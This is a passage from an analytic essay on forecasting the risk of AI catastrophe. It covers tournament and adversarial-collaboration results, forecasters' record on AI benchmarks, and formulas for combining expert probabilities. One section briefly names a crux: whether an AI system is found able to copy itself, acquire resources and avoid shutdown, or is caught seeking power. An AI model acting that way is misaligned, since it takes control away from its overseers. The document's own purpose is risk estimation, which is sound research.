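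Suppose the superforecasters' median for some disaster is 0.4% and the experts' is 3%. Anna thinks the chance is 10%, but predicts that the superforecasters will say 0.5% and the experts 4%. Ben thinks it is 0.3% and assumes that both groups agree with him. Anna gets the better score, even though her own estimate is much further from either median. A forecaster who disagrees with both groups can therefore score well if she predicts their answers accurately.

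The method is meant to make forecasters study the evidence that their thoughtful colleagues will study, because they have to predict what those colleagues will conclude. Its obvious weakness is that it rewards forecasters for knowing their colleagues' opinions rather than the facts. If Helen, the microbiologist, knows that a difficult laboratory step has become easy, she gains from knowing it only if she expects the others to find out. If all the forecasters overlook the same fact, none of them loses money for it.

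Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, compared with 3% among all the AI experts. Hadshar suggests that if the scores reflect general accuracy, the low forecasts deserve more weight. But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people, and the superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who have talked to each other a lot. The result may also be partly circular. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose own view is close to the typical answer will probably predict it well. Karger and colleagues did find that the most worried participants overestimated how worried everyone else was.

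Predictions about other people's answers are also easy to misread. FRI now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about the future of AI. One question asked panellists to predict how other panellists would answer. A panellist who expects 30% of the panel to call progress rapid in 2030 isn't giving a 30% chance of rapid progress, and might be certain that progress will be slow and that the 30% will be wrong. After the criticism in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, FRI issued a correction, which appears with *Introducing LEAP*.

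### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The stalemate may have arisen because the participants hadn't engaged with each other enough. In *The Extinction Tournament*, the writer Scott Alexander noted that the organisers had expected experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill to combine into good shared predictions, but this hadn't happened. He suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions.

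FRI tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together, often with a neutral moderator. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and the two try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people for each side (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*; a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025). The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The worried group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

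Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants debated on an online forum and, every two weeks, had a video call with someone from the other side. On the calls, they summarised each other's views and then looked for questions that might settle the disagreement. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls and stepped in on the forum a few times when people became combative.

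An existential catastrophe, for this project, meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the world's population below one million or its annual output below $1 trillion. These were the estimates of the chance that AI would cause one by 2100:

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
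| Worried | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate explains only part of the five-point fall in the worried group's estimates. Six of the 11 lowered their estimates, and three of those six said it was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited something closer to an argument, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who was correcting a typing error.

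Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys, so misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of the disagreement either. Anyone who thinks the sceptics would be persuaded by hearing the case properly, or the worried experts by meeting an intelligent sceptic, has to explain why 80 hours wasn't enough.

A failure to converge may not be unusual. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% that nobody's had, and 41% that it was complicated. Most of those scholars could presumably run experiments to test their disagreements, but Rosenberg's participants couldn't do that for an event in 2100.

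### What kept them apart

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds. They concentrated on ones that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would alarm the sceptics, while years without one would somewhat reassure the worried group. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration.

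But learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. This expected change is an average over both possible answers, weighted by how likely each person thought them, so a dramatic result that both sides consider unlikely adds little to it. The most informative questions for the worried participants were about how research on controlling AI would go, whereas the sceptics were more interested in new lethal technologies and in AI systems caught seeking power. Evidence that settled one group's doubts would therefore often not change the other group's views.

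Both sides thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of thought. The median sceptic put the probability at 90% and the median worried participant at 88%. The two groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everybody, and how well society would respond.

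The two groups disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in human wellbeing, at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Many of the sceptics were therefore not optimistic about AI, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

The two groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fate of large mammals, which died out on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* adds that the worried group put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader commented that this difference may come from what each side has to argue rather than from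 temperament. A sceptic can say that nothing like this has ever happened, but a person who expects an unprecedented disaster has to explain how it would come about, which takes several steps. Another reader answered that long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, whatever the reason for making them. Both points seem right to me, and they are compatible.

### Giving two minorities equal standing

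A ministry could copy much of this design. In an ordinary poll of AI experts, either the sceptics or the people with very high estimates might be only a handful of respondents, and an average would hide their views. Here each side had 11 members and a turn to speak, and an opponent had to state its case fairly. The published report gives each group's estimates and reasons, without combining the estimates into a single figure.

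Any report of such an exercise should say that equal numbers on each side don't show that the two views are equally common. The design also excluded people with intermediate views. It selected participants whose estimates were below 1% or probably above 10%, so the median researcher in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, who gave 5%, wouldn't have qualified for either side. It also had no place for scholars of welfare algorithms who think that asking for a probability of extinction is a mistake. A ministry that wanted to hear from them would need to add a third group and ask about something other than likelihood.

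The project also didn't treat the two groups quite equally. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for it, recommended members of the worried group, and its staff suggested the background reading on AI risk that the sceptics did beforehand. A fairer version would let the sceptics assign some reading too.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that their Delphi panel couldn't. On this evidence it probably wouldn't, at least for extinction risk. It is better at identifying the source of a disagreement, which would still have helped their readers, because only a few comments explain why the panellists differed about catastrophe.

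### Different definitions or different beliefs?

Saeri and colleagues quote tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 for comparison, which are the medians for the superforecasters and the AI experts. The Delphi panel's average for "dangerous capabilities" alone was 21.5%, about 60 times the higher figure and more than 2,000 times the lower one.

Much of that gap reflects differences in method rather than differing beliefs about AI. The Delphi panel defined a catastrophe as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, while the tournament required 800 million deaths. Covid-19 would easily meet the first threshold but fall far short of the second. The tournament figures are also medians, while the Delphi figures are means, which a minority of very high answers may have raised well above the median. The tournament's forecasts date from October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

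Comparing people's beliefs requires asking them the same question. Everyone in the tournament answered the same question about 2030, and the AI experts' median was still 35 times the superforecasters', a gap that differences in threshold or date can't explain.

Rosenberg and colleagues also provide a rough test of how much the definition matters, because besides existential catastrophe they asked about the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic's answer was 1%, about ten times their initial figure for existential catastrophe. The worried group's median was 32%, not much above their 25% for existential catastrophe. Apparently the sceptics thought that killing most people would be much easier for AI than causing an existential catastrophe, while the worried participants thought that an AI system capable of the first could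 probably do the second. The looser definition cut the ratio between the groups from 250 to 32, although the gap in percentage points grew. The sceptics' figure might be much higher for a threshold of one million deaths, but neither study included that question.

Researchers could easily find out by asking superforecasters and the Delphi panel, in the same month, the same question about a million deaths from AI by 2030, with no mention of money.

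Saeri and colleagues also say that their results are broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This offers only weak reassurance, since 2% and 20% are within an order of magnitude of each other and would justify quite different policies. In their introduction, they write that forecasters in the tournament estimated roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. That was the median of the 29 AI experts. Their sentence omits the more sceptical estimate of 0.38% from the 88 superforecasters, who were three-quarters of the people answering.

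### Who has forecast AI better so far

Events have now settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. On AI, both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters were further off. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability that each group had given to what actually happened on four tests of AI:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
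| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all the settled questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both had been too optimistic about green technology, such as hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Individual members of both groups did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend, or even one that assumes nothing will change. This is partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

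More recent forecasts show the same pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions, including those of the LEAP panel, which he had joined in August 2025. By his account, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Todd was more bullish than most panellists and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Most forecasters also expected that by the end of 2026 AI systems would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person about three hours, but the systems reached that level in April.

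Researchers who publish at top AI conferences also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast was that it would take until about 2054 for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids.

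According to Todd, company leaders made the most accurate predictions and were only slightly too optimistic. If they said something would happen in six months, it tended to take between six and 18. This counts against the argument of critics like Ball that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he had argued in early 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and he chose which predictions to discuss. But he counts his own errors too, and the tournament results, which he had no part in, support the same conclusion. Forecasters didn't underestimate everything, though. Most had correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

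### From benchmarks to extinction

FRI found no link between the tournament participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so the results don't show that people who were right about AI's progress are also right about its dangers. The correlations for the various risks were all close to zero, and the most accurate quarter of participants weren't clearly more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

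The link might be weak because fast progress is only one part of an argument for catastrophe. The argument also requires that AI systems have harmful goals or harmful users, that they can do enormous damage, and that nobody stops them. In the adversarial collaboration, both sides already agreed that very capable AI was coming this century. A sceptic who had underestimated progress on mathematics benchmarks could accept the correction and still think that killing eight billion people is extremely difficult.

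The superforecasters' conditional forecasts suggest how large the correction should be. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median among the AI experts who answered rose from 2% to 6%. So if recent progress convinced a typical superforecaster that such AI was certain to arrive by 2070, their estimate should roughly quadruple, but it would still be below the experts' original 2%.

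Waiting until 2030 won't do much more to show which group is right. If no AI catastrophe happens by then, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability of 99.99% and the AI experts 99.65%. The ratio between those figures is about 1.003, so someone who thought the two groups equally likely to be right should still think them almost equally likely. Only a catastrophe would give strong evidence for one group over the other.

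People who gave a 2.3% chance to an Olympiad gold medal by mid-2025, which then happened, have some reason to distrust their other very small probabilities about AI, including the one in a million they gave for extinction by 2030. That doesn't make 25% a good estimate for 2100. Most of what researchers know about superforecasters' skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within about two years, and the questions in one large comparison were open for an average of 214 days.

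Tracking how the same people's forecasts change may provide better evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first LEAP round to repeat an earlier question, about AI's effect on society by 2040. If only the sceptics who were surprised by the past year's progress raise their estimates of harm, that would show which parts of their view depended on AI progressing slowly.

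*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and are faster and cheaper than a hired team of superforecasters. A government could already ask one to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, but Alexander's main open question is how well this skill extends to less ordinary questions, such as conditional ones. The best AI forecaster, like the superforecasters, earned its record on events that happened soon enough to check.

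## How differing expert estimates are weighted and combined

A ministry that asks several experts for the probability of an AI catastrophe usually wants one figure for its report, so somebody has to choose a formula for combining the answers. When a few experts disagree sharply with the rest, the choice of formula can change the result by a factor of 40.

### Three formulas and ten experts

Suppose a ministry asks ten experts for the chance that AI will help someone kill a million people within ten years. Eight say 0.1% and two say 20%.

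The median is the middle answer. The ministry sorts the ten answers and averages the fifth and sixth, which are both 0.1%, so the median is 0.1%. It would be the same if the two worried experts had not answered.

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the answers divided by ten:

(8 × 0.1% + 2 × 20%) ÷ 10 = 40.8% ÷ 10 = 4.08%

The two worried experts account for 40 of those 40.8 points, so a fifth of the panel supplies nearly all of the result.

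The geometric mean of odds takes a little longer. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 0.1% becomes 1/999 and 20% becomes 1/4. The ministry multiplies the ten odds together, takes the tenth root, and turns the result back into a probability:

((1/999)⁸ × (1/4)²)^(1/10) ≈ 0.00302

0.00302 ÷ 1.00302 ≈ 0.30%

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests that combining expert estimates is most naturally thought of as taking an ordinary average of the logarithms of their odds.

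The formulas also respond differently when some of the experts change their minds:

| Formula | Original answers | The eight say 0.001% instead | The two say 80% instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.30% | 0.008% | 0.52% |
| Arithmetic mean | 4.08% | 4.00% | 16.08% |

If the eight sceptics among the ten experts each lower their estimate a hundredfold, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls by a factor of 40. A single estimate of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other nine experts said. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) states that averaging probabilities tends to preserve disagreement, while the geometric method emphasises consensus and is sensitive to probabilities near zero.

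If the ministry has promised to act on any risk above 1%, it will act only if its statistician chooses the arithmetic mean over the other two formulas. Counting how often each formula was on the right side of 50% for past events may not tell her which to choose. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) prove in *Every pooling rule has its world* that, with two experts, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds always fall on the same side of 50%. The two means can fall on opposite sides with larger panels, but she would still learn more by scoring how close each formula's probabilities came to what happened.

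### When each formula is right

The best argument for the median is that it is resistant to mistakes. One sceptic in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had to correct a typing error, and an expert who typed 20 instead of 0.2 would add nearly two percentage points to this panel's arithmetic mean. But the median is equally insensitive to extreme estimates that are correct. The four highest of the panel's ten estimates could all be 99% without changing it.

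An expert who says 0.001% instead of 0.1% is claiming to have much stronger evidence that the disaster won't happen. The argument for the geometric mean is that the combined figure should arguably reflect that strength. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets the geometric method as averaging the experts' evidence. The method also gives the same result whether the updating on new information happens before or after the averaging. If everyone learns something that triples the odds of a disaster, the geometric mean of their odds also triples. With the arithmetic mean, the ministry gets 8.8% if the experts update before it averages their answers, and 11.3% if it averages first and updates the result.

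Tammet and colleagues describe a case in which the geometric mean is exactly right. Two experts have separate evidence, and both overstate it by squaring the odds, so an expert whose evidence justifies odds of 4 to 1 reports 16 to 1. They also note that in some forecasting tournaments, analysts improved the combined forecasts by averaging the log-odds and then moving the result further from 50%. Multiplying the average log-odds by 1.5 would reduce the ministry's figure from 0.30% to about 0.02%, leaving the two worried experts with almost no influence on the result.

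The arithmetic mean is right when the experts describe different possible situations and only one of them is real. Tammet and colleagues give the example of a question about "Cambridge", which could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the answer is 30% likely to be yes for one city and 80% for the other, and the question is equally likely to mean either, the overall chance of a yes is 55%. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* starts from a similar problem, in which one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and you don't know which to trust.

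The arithmetic mean also has a practical advantage for anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected number of deaths from a disaster that would kill a million people is 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 200,000, or 40,800, which matches the arithmetic mean of 4.08%. A ministry that used the geometric mean would plan for about 3,000 deaths.

Averages of any kind are wrong if every expert has independent evidence. Suppose all ten experts started from a 1% chance, and each then learned something the others didn't know, which cut the odds about tenfold for eight of them and raised the odds about 25-fold for the other two. Combining all of this evidence gives a probability of roughly one in 17 million, far below any expert's own estimate. That figure isn't credible, because AI experts read the same papers and talk to each other, so the eight sceptics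 are probably relying on much the same considerations.

For AI catastrophe, the arithmetic mean seems the better choice. The sceptics and worried experts in the adversarial collaboration understood each other's arguments but disagreed about how the world changes, so their disagreement is closer to the Cambridge example than to ten noisy readings of one instrument. But using the mean leaves the ministry vulnerable to exaggeration, since any one of the ten experts could raise the mean by almost ten percentage points by answering 100%.

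### Cooke's classical model

All three formulas treat the experts as equally reliable. The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model instead weights them by how well they answer test questions. Analysts have applied it to nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long eruption on the island of Montserrat.

The test questions are about quantities in the experts' field, such as how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef tested positive for salmonella. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert usually gives three figures: a low one that she thinks the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle estimate, and a high one that she thinks it has a 95% chance of falling below.

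The calibration score measures how well these ranges match reality. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should see about one true value below her low figure, nine between the low and middle figures, nine between the middle and high figures, and one above the high figure. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula for how far her results depart from this:

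T = 2N × Σ s × ln(s/p)

Here N is the number of questions, s is the share of true values that fell in each of the four bins, and p is the share expected in each (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%). The score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large. An expert whose ranges contain the true value for 16 of 20 questions, with hits and misses each split evenly between the upper and lower bins, scores about 0.62. The score falls to about 0.006 if the ranges contain it for only 12.

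An expert could do well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, the analyst takes an interval wide enough to hold every expert's figures and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. The score measures how much more concentrated the expert's probabilities are than an even spread over that interval.

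An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. Calibration usually affects the weight more because it varies much more between experts. For example, if two experts had calibration scores of 0.006 and 0.62, the first would get only about 2% of their combined weight, even with twice the information score.

Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst tries different cut-offs, scores each resulting combination on the test questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the one that scores best.

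This usually eliminates most of the panel. Across 45 published studies with 453 experts, Calleo found that three-quarters of the experts had a calibration score below 0.05, and that the model typically gave the weight to the best one or two. The model could therefore produce almost any figure between 0.1% and 20% for the ministry's panel, depending on which experts did well on the salmonella questions. It doesn't favour majority or minority views, but either can determine the whole result.

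Weights based on test scores avoid deferring to reputation or self-confidence. Cooke writes in the magazine Resources that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status. In a study of sea-level rise, the experts also rated their own expertise, but the analysts didn't use those ratings in the weights, according to *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*.

### Does it beat equal weights?

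According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Cooke's method beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases in an early comparison. But the researchers scored the results with Cooke's own formula and on the same questions they had used to set the weights, which may have favored his method.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, ran a fairer test on 49 later studies with 530 experts. They set the weights using about 80% of each study's test questions and scored the results on the rest. Cooke's weights scored better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. However, they calculated the scores with Cooke's formula, and the gain came from narrower ranges. Average calibration was slightly worse than with equal weights (0.43 against 0.54).

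The same paper compares plain forecasting errors, which are easier to interpret, although it seems to have tested the weights on the same questions used to set them. Simply averaging the experts' middle estimates typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining their full ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining those ranges with the most refined version of Cooke's weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from using full ranges instead of single figures, and the weights reduced the remaining error by only about a tenth.

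Cooke and colleagues also tested whether some experts are better than others or just luckier. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Chance alone would produce two or three such studies. Experts therefore differ in skill, though the researchers estimate that luck could explain the differences in performance in about a fifth of panels.

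The cut-off is harder to defend. In Calleo's simulations, Cooke's weights without a cut-off reduced errors on new questions by 14% to 19% compared with equal weights. With the cut-off, the improvement was at most about 6%, and some panels did slightly worse than with equal weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested Cooke's weights on panels of language models and found that they gave the best overall balance, though not the best result on every measure. They were most useful when some of the models were unreliable. These findings suggest giving better experts more weight without excluding anyone, which also helps preserve minority views.

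### Test questions for something that has never happened

According to *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, test questions should be closely related to the question that matters. Ideally, their answers are unknown when the experts respond but become known afterwards, according to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*. Food-borne disease suits this because new infection figures appear every year.

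Nothing similar exists for a million deaths from AI, let alone extinction. The main obstacle is the lack of comparable past decades, not the low probability. If there had been 20 such decades, an expert who gave each a 20% chance of disaster would have expected about four disasters, and it would be fairly clear by now whether she was too worried.

An analyst could ask experts related questions that will be answered soon, such as how many serious AI-assisted cyberattacks will occur next year, or what share of novices can finish a laboratory task with a chatbot's help. It is doubtful that skill on these questions carries over to forecasting catastrophe. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, participants' accuracy on questions that were later resolved was unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk.

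Measuring experts' calibration would also take many questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports an objection from Bolger and Rowe that ten questions are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated. They calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Equal weights avoid this problem because they don't depend on measured calibration.

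Even 20 questions may provide less information than they seem to, because Cooke's calibration score assumes that the answers are independent. In one study Calleo examined, eight of the 21 questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in different parts of the world, so a global surge in violence would throw off an expert's answers to all eight. Calleo estimates that the 21 questions contained about as much information as 11 independent ones, though the estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. In simulations with strongly related questions, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below a level that only 5% should fall below.

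Using AI test questions to set weights would be particularly prone to double counting. The tournament's four tests of AI progress all surprised forecasters in the same direction. An analyst who used all four would mostly be counting one surprise four times, and might give nearly all the weight to people who had expected rapid progress.

### Splitting a catastrophe into steps

If nobody can test the experts on the whole question, an organiser can still divide it into parts they know something about. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this for AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and have tried it in depth on cyberattacks. They break the risk down into the number of attackers, how often each one attempts an attack, the chance that every step succeeds, and the damage.

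These figures come from the IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi method whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first studies the evidence and estimates alone, giving the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and her confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. For example, she might estimate how likely a crime group is to develop a certain kind of malware if the hardest task its AI model can do is a particular coding problem. The experts then discuss their answers, with superforecasters probing their reasons, and each expert revises her estimate. Finally, the organisers aggregate the revised estimates.

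Dividing a question into steps can show what experts disagree about. For example, the ministry could ask separately whether someone will try to cause a pandemic with AI's help, whether they will manage the laboratory work, and whether the resulting outbreak will kill a million people.

| Step | The eight | The two |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tries | 80% | 80% |
| The laboratory work succeeds | 0.25% | 50% |
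| The outbreak kills a million | 50% | 50% |
| All three (multiplied) | 0.1% | 20% |

All ten experts agree about two of the three steps. Helen, the hospital microbiologist, is one of the worried experts and has seen a difficult procedure become easy. If the other nine have never worked in a microbiology laboratory, they may want to hear from her before the ministry averages the estimates. The ministry could also fund a trial in which amateurs attempt harmless versions of the procedure with and without AI. The trial wouldn't settle the disagreement, but it would be far more useful than another round of estimates for the whole catastrophe.

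The drawback is that errors multiply too. If an expert gives twice the true probability at each of five steps, her final figure will be 2⁵, or 32, times the true one, even though each overestimate may seem forgivable by itself. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but a generally optimistic or pessimistic expert will tend to err in the same direction each time.

Other errors make the total too low. If several independent routes lead to the same disaster, the chance that at least one succeeds is one minus the chance that all of them fail, so two routes with a 1% chance each give 1.99%. A route that nobody thought of adds nothing to this total, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the usual allowance for such routes to keep the model simple. They also warn that their method probably underestimates risks where a few extreme events cause most of the damage. This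 is a serious limitation for estimating catastrophic risk, and they recommend modelling such risks separately.

The order of the calculation also affects how much minority views count. Suppose that instead of disagreeing about one step, the eight sceptics say 10% for each of three steps and the two worried experts say about 58% for each. Their totals are still 0.1% and 20%. If the ministry averages each step across the panel and then multiplies the averages, it gets 0.76%. If it multiplies each expert's own answers and then averages the totals, it gets 4.08%, as before.

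Murray and colleagues keep each expert's answers together. In each run of a computer simulation, they pick one expert at random and use only that person's estimates. With the ministry's panel, about one run in five would use a worried expert's estimates. Over many runs, the average would approach 4.08%, and the spread of results would show that the experts are split into two groups.

In this method, experts also give ranges for quantities like the number of attackers. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, considers this essential. He argues that single best guesses about quantities are sometimes so far off that adding more experts makes the average worse, but that adding experts does help when they give full probability distributions.

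Building one risk model this way can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the relevant danger. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, and he objected to all three, which is some evidence that experts take the process seriously.

### Groups, skewed samples and surprising answers

Organisers without test questions can weight experts by their track records. *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023) describes how the forecasting site Metaculus gives more weight to people whose earlier predictions were accurate. Organisers can also give each stakeholder group an equal share. Suppose the eight sceptics work at universities and AI companies, and the two worried experts work at safety organisations. If the organiser gives half the weight to each camp, the average is 10.05%.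 If she counts universities and companies as separate groups, so that each of the three groups gets a third, the average falls to 6.73%, even though the individual estimates are the same.

Re-weighting is meant to correct a sample that doesn't match the population. If safety researchers are 20% of the panel but only 5% of the field, the organiser can reduce their combined weight to 5%. If they put the risk at 20% and everyone else puts it at 0.1%, the weighted average is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.1%. The organiser has to assume that the safety researchers who took part think like those who didn't, and has to decide who belongs to the field, which is also a problem for surveys of AI researchers.

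The "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted on average, even if most people chose another answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and what share of others would say yes. Most people wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who knew that the capital is Harrisburg said no, but they expected to be outnumbered because they could see why others would get it wrong. As a result, "no" got more votes than predicted, so the rule picks it.

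Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The art results are the most relevant to catastrophic risk. Art professionals know that most works are cheap, so they hesitate to call any given work expensive. A typical professional had about a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but the majority vote was right only about 10% of the time. Prelec and colleagues explain that the professionals all rely on the same knowledge that expensive art is rare, and a vote counts that knowledge again for every voter. A panel on AI could easily overcount the knowledge that catastrophes are rare in the same way.

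To use the rule, the ministry would need to ask a question with fixed answers, such as whether the chance of a million deaths is above 1%. Two of the ten experts would say yes. If the eight sceptics expected 5% of the panel to say yes and the two worried experts expected 30%, the average prediction would be 10%. The actual share, 20%, is higher, so "yes" would be surprisingly popular and would win. If the average prediction were 30%, "no" would win.

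The "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. It doesn't require anyone to know the answer in advance, which is useful for questions about extinction, but it assumes that people's predictions of the vote reflect what they know about the subject. AI experts have read surveys of one another, so they may just repeat the latest published percentage. The most worried participants in the 2022 tournament also overestimated how worried everyone else was. That would raise the predicted number of "yes" votes on whether AI will cause extinction and make "yes" less likely to win, though it has no bearing on whether those participants were right about AI. People could also cheat by giving a low prediction for the answer they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with payments that reward honest answers.

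These methods differ in whom they treat as the best judges:

| Method | Result for the ten experts | Presumed best judges |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 4.08% | All ten equally |
| Cooke's weights | Anywhere from 0.1% to 20% | Whoever did best on the test questions |
| Half the weight for each camp | 10.05% | Both camps equally, whatever their size |
| Re-weighting to match the field | 1.1% | The field as a whole |
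| Surprisingly popular rule | Yes or no to "above 1%?" | People who know something most others don't, and realise it |

### Accuracy or representation

Weighting by accuracy makes sense for questions of fact. Whether an amateur can make a dangerous virus doesn't depend on how many stakeholder groups think so, and a small camp shouldn't get half the weight just because it is a separate camp. The weights for the ministry's estimate should depend on who is likely to be right, as far as anyone can tell.

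How much risk to accept, and who should bear it, are partly questions about values. Nobody can write test questions for them, because there is no true value to compare the answers with. Someone who is excellent at predicting salmonella counts has no special claim to decide whether a 0.1% chance of a million deaths is worth faster drug discovery. Here it is reasonable to weight people so that they represent everyone who would live with the result, including those who would lose their jobs or be more exposed to the danger. (Even then, a formula that rewards broad agreement, like the consensus scores on deliberation platforms, can hide what particular groups fear.)

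Representation can also improve accuracy. According to *Forecasting* (2020), the quality of an average depends on the expertise of the individuals and the diversity of the crowd. A panel of only machine-learning researchers might know very little about laboratories, and Helen would improve it even if she had never made a forecast. This is a reason to invite people with different knowledge, but it doesn't justify giving every group the same weight afterwards.

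Weighting by accuracy can also fail to favour the most accurate experts if the test questions suit one kind of expert. In Calleo's simulations, the standard score most heavily penalised people who were well calibrated but had no inside information, because a shared surprise affected more of their answers. An organiser who relies on such weights should at least check whether the weights have excluded everyone from one discipline or one side of the argument, and publish the equally weighted result next to the weighted one.

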